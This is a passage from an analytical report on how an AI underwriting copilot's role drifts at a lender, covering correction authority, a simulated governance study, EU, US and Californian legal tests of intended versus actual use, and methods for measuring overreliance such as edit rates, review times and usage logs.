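Suppose the provisional boundary contains only the underwriter and the copilot. She can't fix the cause of the unread files. If the boundary also includes her manager, he can reduce her workload, but then applications pile up. Only the head of lending can hire a sixth underwriter, accept slower decisions, or have the copilot tested and approved for screening. Each of these choices would be an exercise of correction authority, the power to restrict, redesign, re-approve or stop a use. The boundary therefore has to include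 the head of lending and a way for news of the unread files to reach that person.

The lender also needs a practical limit on the boundary, which could otherwise extend to the provider, the provider's investors and the housing market. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), as quoted by the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, advises focusing on "those parts of the system over which the system designers have some control". The lender can't retrain the provider's model, so the model's development stays outside the boundary. It may be able to decide when to accept an update and which features to switch on, so those decisions belong inside.

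The provider will set its own boundary, and a harm can go unaddressed if the provider and the organisation using the copilot each leave it to the other. Jorgensen and colleagues found that organisations using other companies' AI had less control over how it worked, and that poor visibility between organisations could make failures harder to trace and correct. A contract that requires notice of changes would help. The law also has its own rules about when to assess combined systems together, and these may not match either organisation's boundary.

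### Testing a framework on a copilot

A lender that follows this procedure still needs its staff to act on what they find. Many organisations look to general frameworks for help, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. This voluntary framework groups the work under four functions, which are roughly govern (assigning responsibilities), map (describing the system and its setting), measure (assessing the risks) and manage (acting on them). It treats AI as part of a social setting as well as a technical one, so in principle it can cover a whole lending workflow.

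Simons and Broniatowski used their simulation to explore whether people at different levels of a lender could apply the framework in this way. GPT-5.5 answered as a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager or a system owner (the employee closest to the tool). Each prompt paired the scoring model or the copilot with one of three hard cases: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, or workflow drift with overreliance. GPT-5.5 gave five answers for each of the 24 combinations, 120 in total.

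An answer had "full fit" if the language model that scored it gave it top marks on all three boundary tests. It had "governance value" if the proposed work would help the organisation see, decide or correct something, and connected different levels of the organisation. For "risk reduction", it also had to describe a concrete way the work would make harm less likely or less serious. The table shows how many answers met each standard.

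| Hard case | Scoring model: full fit | Scoring model: governance value | Scoring model: risk reduction | Copilot: full fit | Copilot: governance value | Copilot: risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly justified refusal | 20 of 20 | 8 | 6 | 9 of 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Apparent disparity | 20 of 20 | 13 | 8 | 8 of 20 | 15 | 4 |
| Drift and overreliance | 20 of 20 | 6 | 3 | 16 of 20 | 7 | 0 |
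| All cases | 60 of 60 | 27 | 17 | 33 of 60 | 30 | 5 |

Governance value was about as common for the copilot as for the scoring model, but risk reduction was much rarer for the copilot. In the drift case, 16 of the 20 copilot answers had full fit and none achieved risk reduction. Simons and Broniatowski conclude that an organisation can see drift without having a way to correct it.

The differences between roles were larger. All 30 answers from the top executive had governance value, compared with 18 from the line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner. All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and working out who was responsible for what, so poor understanding doesn't explain the gap. Simons and Broniatowski attribute it to authority. An executive can pause a system or pay for a correction, while a system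 owner can write a good monitoring plan that nobody with power acts on. They call this the visibility-authority problem, where the people nearest the work may notice a risk first but the people who can act on it are further away.

This is a plausible account of the lender, but the simulation gives it little support. Part of the result comes from how Simons and Broniatowski defined their measures. An answer needed a connection to authority to earn governance value, and an executive starts with authority. The scorer gave governance value to 57 answers. The same number passed a separate measure of whether the work could move through the organisation, and the two counts match in every role. Simons and Broniatowski accept that these are not independent findings. Risk reduction also required governance value by definition.

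The simulated executives also knew more than real ones would. Every role received a description of the hard case, so the top executive in the drift case learned about the drift from the prompt. The lender's head of lending has the authority but doesn't know about the drift. Similarly, the prompts stated each system's purpose clearly, and all 120 answers got full marks for meaning determinacy. The simulation therefore provides almost no evidence about that test, which a real copilot may be especially likely to fail.

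The zero in the drift case is only weak evidence of a difference between the two systems, because the scoring model's count in the same case was just 3 of 20. If the systems were equally hard to fix, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 23% of the time. A gap as large as the overall one, 17 to 5, would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. But that calculation covers only GPT-5.5's answers to these prompts, not how a lender's own managers would respond.

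The study has no human participants and covers only one industry and two invented systems, and nobody has validated its scoring against what happens in real organisations. Simons and Broniatowski describe the work as theory-building and propose repeating it with people and several raters, so for now its findings are hypotheses. The lender could roughly check one of them by asking its underwriters and its executives separately what share of files the underwriters read. If the underwriters' answers are close to the records and the executives' are far too high, the lender has a visibility-authority problem.

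### Does a wide boundary dilute responsibility?

If the boundary includes the copilot, the underwriter, her manager, the committee and the head of lending, each person can blame the others or the copilot for a bad decision. Philosophers of technology call this the problem of many hands. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier technological disasters, lists the diffusion of accountability through complex systems as one of the lessons that AI developers haven't learned. Leveson likewise counts diffused responsibility and authority among the causes of an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Responsibility was similarly diffused when the false football match spread through a police force.

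The lender can draw a wide boundary and still make one person responsible for each action inside it, because the boundary settles what the lender examines. The objection does hold if no one is named. Here, the head of lending is responsible for the workload, the employee who maintains the copilot for the system prompt, and the underwriter for what she signs. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technology for managing emergencies, says that shared responsibility should be traceable and actionable. It gives the example of a log that records both the decision an operator approved and what the operator could see at the time. For the lender, such a log might show that the underwriter had the summary open but not the bank statements, and how many files she still had to finish that day.

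A narrow boundary may dilute responsibility even more. If the lender governs only the product, nobody is accountable for how workload affects the way people use the copilot, because workload falls outside the boundary.

### Does it cost too much?

Mapping the work is fairly quick. Interviewing the lender's five underwriters, their manager, a committee member, the employee who maintains the copilot and the head of lending for 45 minutes each would take less than seven hours. Drawing and checking the map would take longer, but probably days rather than months.

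Some evidence suggests that control-structure analysis can cost less than a standard alternative. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, a long-established method in which experts search a design for possible deviations. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team with less than half as many people and less than half the time found the flaw without knowing about the fire. This is a single comparison, reported by a leading advocate of STPA, who says that relative costs need more research.

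The larger expense comes after the mapping. Simons and Broniatowski note that meetings, dashboards and policies are the easy part of adopting a framework, while redesigning work or slowing it down is harder. If the lender wants somebody to read every file, it has to pay a sixth underwriter. Files were already going unread without one, and the wider boundary made this visible. The lender might reasonably decide that the reading isn't worth a salary, particularly for small loans. If so, it should make that decision openly and test the copilot for the role it now has.

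A lender also doesn't need the widest boundary for every tool. If a copilot only tidies the minutes of staff meetings, a product test and an occasional look at how people use it may be enough. Under the procedure, the lender widens the boundary only when a problem is serious enough to need correcting and a correction within the current boundary can't reach its cause.

### Does it blame the reviewer?

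Including the underwriter in the system means recording what she opens, how long she reads and which errors she misses. The lender could use those records against her when a loan goes bad. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for a failure can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

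One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he needed to lower it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as software, although in flight it works as a combination of software, hardware and people. No certificate covers how these interact, so if the autopilot does what its certificate requires, the pilot is the only part left that can have failed.

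The same reasoning applies to a lender that certifies only its copilot. Once the drafts pass their test, the underwriter seems the obvious cause of any bad decision. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives a similar example, in which a chatbot recommends an unsafe medicine and a nurse gets the blame for not catching it. A boundary around the reviewer and the copilot is hardly better. It produces detailed evidence about her lapses but none about her workload, so the people who set the workload escape scrutiny. The objection therefore counts most strongly against the two middle boundaries, and is a reason to include her managers in the system.

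A wide boundary won't automatically protect the person overseeing a copilot from blame. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had an AI system limit its overseers to six, four, two or one choices. The number of choices made no difference to how responsible participants considered the AI or its developer. So people may not shift responsibility towards whoever narrowed their options, even when they have only one. Faas and colleagues recommend designs that help overseers understand how responsibility is distributed and give them the knowledge and control they need to be responsible.

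Timing may also matter. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the press reported those accidents, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians largely escaped blame. A lender that records who controls the workload before anything goes wrong is less likely to blame the underwriter afterwards.

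She is still responsible for some things. If she signs a statement that she read a file when she didn't, the statement is false whatever her workload. But even the most conscientious underwriter couldn't read every file at that pace, and whoever set the workload is responsible for the ones she has no time to read.

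## How the law treats intended use and actual use

By the ninth month, the lender's approval for the copilot still covers summarising and drafting, but the underwriter decides some loans after reading only the summary. Whether this gap has legal consequences depends on the rule. Some rules are based on the purpose the copilot's seller declared, others on how far its output affected a decision, and a few on whether somebody used it beyond its approved scope.

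The law's treatment also depends on who is borrowing. European law on AI and personal data mostly protects people rather than companies, and the joinery firm is a company. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that assesses only companies, or companies and the owners backing their loans, isn't high-risk. A self-employed borrower counts as a natural person, unless the system uses only business data. Suppose the lender has a European branch with the same copilot, and a self-employed joiner applies there for €40,000. His file includes his household bank statements and his record of repaying personal debts.

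### The declared purpose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes extensive duties for high-risk systems, which include systems intended to evaluate a person's creditworthiness. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, according to its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A lender's internal approval isn't on that list. If the provider sells the copilot for assessing borrowers, it is high-risk from its first day at the branch, even if the lender approved it only for other tasks. An underwriter who starts using it to assess borrowers is then departing from the use her employer approved, but she is using it as the provider intended.

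The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May, would make it hard for a provider to narrow a system's purpose with a disclaimer. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Forbidding a use in the terms of service won't help if the provider's own examples promote it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) comments that this standard may be hard to meet, because many providers market general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. A regulator could cite Microsoft's lending scenario, in which the software helps to assess a loan application, if Microsoft also promoted that use for loans to individuals.

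A high-risk system also stays in that category when a person makes the final decision. The Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. The draft calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant", and a system's actual influence on decisions becomes relevant mainly when a provider claims an exemption. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) instead reads the draft as making that influence the key consideration.

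Article 6(3) gives that exemption to systems intended for one of four limited roles: a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting departures from past decision patterns, or preparing for an assessment. The reasoning is that such systems don't materially influence the outcome. The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies, documents the reasons and registers the system. The draft gives no examples of exempt credit systems, but some of its examples from other fields, mostly public benefits, closely resemble the copilot's tasks.

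| What the copilot produces | Closest example in the draft | Result in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the joiner's file | A summary of medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits | Exempt, because the system only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports |
| A list of missing documents | Software that flags incomplete forms so that applicants can complete them | Could be exempt as a narrow procedural task |
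| A list of concerns | Software that flags possible irregularities in benefit claims for investigation | High-risk, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal |
| An answer about which concern matters most | A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about one person's claim | High-risk, because the answers materially influence the decision |

By analogy, the copilot that the lender approved was probably high-risk before anyone's habits changed, because it listed concerns. The exemption is also unavailable to a system that profiles people, which includes evaluating someone's economic situation from personal data. The draft memo seems to do this when it sets out the case for and against lending to the joiner. The provider couldn't avoid this by splitting the copilot into modules, because the Commission would assess the components as one system if together they materially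 influence a decision.

Drift is easier to see with a simpler copilot that only summarises files and lists missing documents. Its provider has registered it as exempt. The law firm Freshfields notes that human involvement can support a claim to the exemption, and it is essential in the draft's example of medical reports. In the first month, the underwriter reads every file. By the ninth, she skips 11 of 30, so the review that justified the exemption often doesn't happen. But the copilot may well stay exempt, because the exemption depends on what the provider intended.

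The Act's high-risk duties, including the deployer's duty to monitor the system, do not apply to an exempt system. The deployer therefore does not have to do the monitoring that could show that the system no longer qualifies for the exemption.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

The EU AI Act deals with changes of purpose after sale mainly through Article 25. If a deployer changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the deployer takes on a provider's duties. It would then have to manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation, ensure that the system allows for logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements.

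If the head of lending told underwriters to have the copilot rank applicants, Article 25 would clearly apply. The actual drift is a harder case because nobody decided on it. One argument against applying Article 25 is that the Act has a separate category, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose. That category would be empty if every such use modified the purpose.

The argument for applying it is that the lender is responsible for how its staff use the copilot. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes the Commission's guidelines on the Act's transparency rules, under which a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for "the manner of the actual use". The lender is the deployer here, and it planned its staffing around the underwriter's faster pace.

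The line between misuse and a new purpose could sensibly depend on what the managers know. If only the underwriter knows that she decides from summaries, this looks like misuse. Once her managers know and keep the workload at 30 files, the lender can hardly deny that it has given the copilot a new purpose. But this rule would reward managers for not asking how staff use the copilot. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

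A lender that becomes a provider will need help from the original provider. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that this year's amendments specify the information, technical access and assistance that the original provider must give, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for a breach. The Act's 2024 text exempted providers that had clearly ruled out changing their system into a high-risk one. If that exemption still applies, the lender could have to meet a provider's duties without much of the original provider's knowledge of the system.

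If the copilot was high-risk all along, the lender has a deployer's duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system operates. These duties relate more directly to how the copilot is actually used. If the instructions tell reviewers to read the file, an underwriter who skips it isn't following them, and a lender that gives her 30 files a week is arguably not supporting her. The monitoring duty adds less for banks, because they can meet it by following the governance rules in financial services law.

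Article 26 also requires the lender to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them. The change took nine months, so by the time anyone investigated, the lender could have deleted every log from the weeks when the underwriter still checked each draft against the file.

Article 27 may be more useful for detecting drift. Under the 2024 text, deployers that use high-risk systems to assess people's credit must first assess the effects on people's rights, including a description of the process in which they will use the systems. They must update this assessment when it becomes out of date. By the ninth month, a deployer updating it honestly would report that underwriters no longer read every file.

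None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirmed both dates on 3 December. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards.

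The guidelines on classification aren't final either. On 20 November the Legal 500 reported that the Commission hadn't yet adopted them. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, had said that adoption was scheduled for the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

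A transitional rule could keep some copilots outside the high-risk rules for longer. According to the Legal 500, a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Role drift changes how people work without changing the system's design. In 2029 the lender could argue that the copilot it introduced in 2026 is still outside the rules, however its underwriters now use it. A regulator might reply that the lender had put a new high-risk system into service by changing the copilot's purpose, which raises the same uncertainty about Article 25.

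### Influence on the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the joiner's loan. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent, all subject to safeguards. Refusing a loan can be significant enough, but it is harder to tell whether a decision is based "solely" on automated processing when a person signs it.

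The EU Court of Justice took a broad view of what counts as an automated decision in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the referring German court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

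In the first month, the joiner would probably have no claim under Article 22, because the underwriter reads his file, forms her own view and is free to ignore the draft. By the ninth month, he would have a better argument if the concerns the copilot flagged almost always decided the outcome. European data-protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

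But SCHUFA concerned a number that effectively decided the outcome. It isn't clear whether a lender can "draw strongly" on two pages of prose with no recommendation. Evidence that the underwriter refuses nearly every applicant for whom the copilot's write-up includes serious concerns wouldn't be conclusive. If the concerns were well founded, a careful underwriter who read every file would refuse most of those applicants too.

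California's regulations on automated decision-making technology set a more precise test. They cover technology whose output a business uses to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the technology is covered, the business must generally notify people before using it, explain it on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

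Suppose the joiner lived in California. The regulations leave out much of the data used in personal lending because a federal privacy law covers it, but that law doesn't cover business loans. In the first month, the underwriter would meet all three conditions. In the ninth, she still understands the drafts and has the authority to decide, but on 11 of her 30 weekly files she looks at no other information. For those files, the lender could be deciding without human involvement in the legal sense, even though a person reads the draft and signs the memo. The lender might reply that the summary already contains everything relevant, but it would have to show this, and a summary that left out something like the fire at the joinery firm would weaken its case.

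Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, set a much lower threshold. It covered systems that are a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as lending, meaning that their output helps make the decision and can alter the outcome. The copilot's summary could meet that test in the first month as easily as in the ninth. The act also addressed role drift unusually directly, by requiring some impact assessments to state how far a system's use had varied from the uses its developer intended. Legislators tried to rewrite the act in 2025 and then postponed its start to 30 June 2026, so its original wording is more useful as an example of a broad influence test than as a guide to a lender's current duties in Colorado.

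### Use outside the approved scope

US bank regulators describe the risk of role drift quite directly in their April guidance on model risk, but that guidance excludes copilots. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It warns that even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. A bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose should consider analysing the new use and its limitations, and review its existing controls. The guidance also mentions monitoring the conditions in which the use of a model that a bank considers immaterial could become material.

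This would be good advice for the lender. If it had treated the copilot as such a model, somebody might have looked into the new use in the third month, when the underwriter began asking which concern mattered most. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", a critical review by independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. The employee who maintains the system prompt might have the expertise but couldn't change the workload.

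A footnote in the guidance leaves banks to work out suitable controls for copilots and other generative AI through their own risk management. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can act against unsafe or unsound practices. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks still have to govern generative AI, and the footnote supports this.

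The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC's newer framework for examiners covers scope drift, but it creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't supervise nonbank lenders.

A much older US law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to the lender whether or not it is a bank. Under the Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, either with the refusal or on request. The official commentary says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The rule protects businesses as well as individuals. Since the joinery firm's sales were above $1 million last year, the lender has to give reasons only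 if the firm asks in writing within 60 days of hearing about the refusal.

This duty is the same in the first month and the ninth, but drift makes it easier to breach. Suppose the underwriter refuses the joinery firm because of its late payments but leaves the copilot's sentence about the housebuilder's contract in her memo, and the lender copies that sentence into its letter. The letter is inaccurate, even if the contract is a real risk. If the sentence persuaded her, the letter is accurate, even though she might never have thought of the reason herself. Regulation B therefore covers false reasons but not a copilot's reframing of the decision. It would also be hard to prove that a reason was false, because the draft, the memo and the letter would all agree.

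US law considers reliance when determining whether software is regulated as a medical device, but only the reliance that the product's maker intends. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some decision-support software from this regulation. For a hospital copilot that summarises patients' records and suggests diagnoses, one condition of the exemption is that it must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

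If the hospital's doctors start accepting suggestions without reviewing the basis for them, the software can still meet that condition, because its maker never intended them to do so. Under the FDA's rules, an authorised device also doesn't acquire a new intended use just because its manufacturer knows that health professionals use it in an unapproved way. That rule wouldn't protect a manufacturer that started to promote such use. The hospital's drift could therefore leave the copilot's legal status unchanged, as the lender's could under the AI Act.

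### Comparing the tests

The table applies each rule to the lender's copilot, except in the last row, which covers the hospital's. The first two rows assume the simpler copilot that only summarises files and lists missing documents.

| Rule | First month | Ninth month | Who must act | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 6 | Probably exempt | Probably still exempt | Provider | Instructions, sales material, the registered assessment |
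| AI Act, Article 25 | Doesn't apply | Applies if the lender has modified the purpose | Lender | Managers' instructions; what they knew about actual use |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably doesn't apply | May apply if the output effectively settles the decision | Lender | How often decisions follow the concerns, and whether anyone read the file |
| California's regulations | Don't apply | May apply to the unread files | Lender | Records of what the underwriter opened and analysed |
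| Colorado's act, 2024 wording | Probably applies | Probably applies | Provider and lender | Signs that the output could change an outcome |
| SR 26-2 | Excludes copilots | Excludes copilots | Bank, under its own risk management | A comparison of approved and actual use |
| Regulation B | Applies to every refusal | Applies, with more risk of a false reason | Lender | The refusal letter; the underwriter's own account of her reasons |
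| FDA exemption | Possibly exempt | Possibly still exempt | Manufacturer | Labelling, design and promotion |

The two American influence tests differ in whether they would help a lender notice drift. Colorado's 2024 wording would cover the copilot from the start, so its legal status wouldn't change when its role did. Under California's test, the status changes when the underwriter stops reading files, so a lender that checked for this would discover the drift. But California's test misses reframing. An underwriter who reads the cautious summary and then the whole file counts as fully involved under that test, even if she spends her time on the questions that the summary raised.

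Complaints from refused applicants won't reveal much of the drift either. The underwriter skips files where the copilot has flagged nothing, and most of those probably end in a loan. Refused applicants have cause to invoke Article 22 or ask for reasons, but she still reads most of their files. When she misses a problem in an unread file, the loss usually falls on the lender, and sometimes on a borrower who takes on a loan they can't repay. The guidance that deals most directly with the lender's losses, SR 26-2, excludes the copilot.

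A provider's declared purpose is in documents that a regulator can request. Evidence of actual use exists only if the deployer collects it, so a lender that doesn't record which files its underwriters open may find it easier to defend itself than one that does. A use-based rule could address this by requiring the lender to show that someone reviewed the file.

### Should rules follow the purpose or the use?

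The main argument for purpose-based rules is that a provider has to know its duties before it sells a system. Under the AI Act, the provider classifies the system before putting it on the EU market. At that point, it can't predict that one customer will leave a job unfilled and another will give its underwriters an hour for each file. Under a rule based on the declared purpose, the classification is the same for all those customers, and a regulator can check it from the documents. Such a rule also prevents a provider from escaping its duties by putting a person at the end of the process, which matters because reviewers often miss errors.

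Rules based on actual use are hard to apply when they require notice before the use occurs. Under California's regulations, the lender has to notify the joiner before it uses covered technology to make a decision about him. But whether the copilot is covered depends on whether the underwriter then reads his file, and nobody knows that in advance. A cautious lender would notify every applicant, including those whose files the underwriter reads in full. That may be reasonable, but the joiner could no longer tell from the notice how the lender made its decision.

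The argument for use-based rules is that harm depends on the workplace as well as the product. A purpose-based classification treats a lender that gives its staff time to read the files the same as one that doesn't. It may burden the careful lender with duties it hardly needs, or exempt the careless one. Even strict duties on the provider can't reduce the underwriter's workload. Purpose-based rules can address this by placing duties on deployers too, as Article 26 does, but those duties don't apply if the provider has correctly classified the system as exempt.

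An assessment made before sale cannot describe how a copilot will be used nine months later. For role drift, the case for use-based duties on deployers is therefore stronger than the case for relying on classification alone. This doesn't mean providers should answer for everything their customers do. Providers need a rule they can apply in advance, and a declared purpose, read together with the sales material, is a workable one.

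The EU recently combined the two approaches to address a very different problem, in the AI Act's new prohibition on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to William Fry, a provider breaks the rule if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Those safeguards include measures to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system to make such images.

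A similar rule for copilots could make the provider responsible for features that predictably lead users from summarising to assessing, such as an "assess" button beside "summarise", and the deployer responsible for whether its staff have time to read the files. The deployer's part would be much harder to write than the rule on images, because that rule prohibits the same material in every office, while the amount of reading a file needs depends on the lender and the loan.

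## How to measure the role a copilot plays

A lender that wants to know how its underwriters use the copilot has to collect the evidence itself. It can measure five things: the mix of tasks in the usage logs, how much underwriters edit drafts and how long they spend on them, the share of planted errors they catch, how much their judgement changes after they see a draft, and how decisions differ when the lender withholds drafts at random. Software already records most of the data for the first two. For the other three, the lender has to handle some files differently, but it learns more about how much the copilot influences decisions.

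There is no standard way to measure a copilot's role yet. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories and describes the interaction between people and AI systems as understudied. One workshop participant asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way users change their behaviour as they use a system. Others asked how to set a baseline. The lender's best baseline would be its first month with the copilot, before habits change.

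### The mix of tasks

For this measurement the lender labels each request to the copilot by type and compares the shares in two periods. Suppose that in the first month 70% of requests ask for summaries, 25% for drafts and 5% for something close to a recommendation. By the ninth month the shares are 45%, 25% and 30%. The size of the shift is half the sum of the absolute changes:

shift = ½ × (25 + 0 + 25) = 25 percentage points

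Halving the sum avoids counting the same movement twice, once as a loss for summaries and once as a gain for recommendations. Small shifts are weak evidence that the copilot's role has changed. If the lender labels a sample of 200 requests each month, chance alone would produce a shift of about 4 points on average.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) reports figures of this kind for an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant answers questions about patients from inside the hospital's records software. The hospital first tried it for a month with 28 senior physicians, then opened it to the whole hospital.

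| Purpose of the conversation | Pilot (482 conversations) | Whole hospital, May to October 2025 (14,910 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Diagnosis (pilot) or clinical decision support (whole hospital) | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Writing notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

By the formula above, the mix shifted by 17 points, mostly away from diagnosis. But this doesn't show that any physician changed her habits. The pilot group were volunteers, while the later 1,028 users included nurses and students, who may have had less reason to ask about diagnoses. To detect drift, the hospital would have to follow the same people over time. Conversations about clinical decisions rose from 121 in the pilot month to roughly 316 a month afterwards, although their share fell. A hospital worried about harm to patients would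 want to know both the number and the share.

To protect patients' anonymity, a language model classified each conversation from its title and the user's first message only. The labels can therefore miss later changes of purpose, which Griot and colleagues acknowledge sometimes happened. In the pilot, about four in ten of the users' messages were follow-ups, which the classifier never read. This weakness matters even more for the lender, whose underwriter might begin with "summarise this file" and then ask which concern matters most. If only her first message were labelled, the log would record a summary, so the lender should label every request and have a person check a sample of the labels.

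Even perfect labels would show only what people ask for, not what they do with the answer. One Brussels physician asked what could explain a patient's falling oxygen level. The assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team hadn't considered, and they decided to test whether they could rule it out. Another physician might have asked a similar question and ignored the answer, but both conversations would count as diagnosis in the log.

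### Edits and review time

The lender can compare each draft with the final memo, count the words the underwriter added, deleted or replaced, and divide the total by the number of words in the draft. If she makes 60 changes to a 500-word draft, the edit rate is 12%. Counts like this, known as edit distance, are a common measure in research on AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

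The lender measures review time from the records of when the underwriter opened and closed each document. By the ninth month, her average reading time has fallen from 40 minutes to 25 because she gives 19 files a week the full 40 minutes and never opens the other 11. The average alone doesn't show this, since reading every file faster could produce the same figure, so the lender should also report the share of files that nobody opened.

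A shorter time may reflect either efficiency or neglect. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* covers New York University research in which clinicians replied about 20 seconds faster with AI drafts. They could have typed less or skipped checks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates the problem with two analysts who receive the same draft. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes without checking it, which counts as a much larger time saving.

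Lijo models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error and a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it, her chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). If κ is 20 minutes for the underwriter, she would find 86% of errors in 40 minutes but only 39% in ten. In the same model, a reviewer who knows how often the copilot makes errors should check less as it improves, and stop once errors are too rare to justify the time. Halving the copilot's error rate would justify about 14 minutes' less checking per file, so the lender can't treat every fall in review time as a warning.

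The lender can resolve some of this by auditing finished memos. An auditor who doesn't know which memos began as copilot drafts checks them against the files, and the lender compares the error rates of the two groups. Lijo then divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task to find how long an error can take to fix before the tool stops being worthwhile. If the copilot saves the underwriter 75 minutes per memo and the audit finds five extra wrong memos in every hundred, the limit is 75 ÷ 0.05 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours. The copilot saves time overall only if a wrong memo takes less than that to put right, and a bad loan could easily cost the lender more than 25 hours of work.

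#### Mouse and keyboard behaviour

Some researchers look for signs of overreliance in what people do on screen. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants from two universities three tasks: ranking survival equipment, summarising an article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. A GPT-4 assistant gave participants plausible but false information, such as wrong admission prices. The researchers measured overreliance by how much this information affected the final answers. They also used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. They used software to group similar stretches of behaviour, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and kept the groups consistently linked to high or low overreliance.

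They found five patterns:

- People who overrelied while planning the trip pasted long passages five or six times a minute and rarely edited them. Others pasted one to three times and often revised the text.
- People who relied less on false information often read the task before turning to the assistant.
- In the ranking task, people who overrelied returned to the assistant for almost every item, while others read its answer once and then worked alone.
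- When summarising, people who overrelied scrolled quickly to obvious parts of the page and pasted large blocks. Others edited particular words.
- Some people who overrelied paused, questioned the assistant about its answer and then accepted it anyway.

One participant told the researchers, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." A lender could easily misread this kind of exchange in its logs. An underwriter who asks the copilot many follow-up questions may seem sceptical, but she may be checking its claims only against its own explanations.

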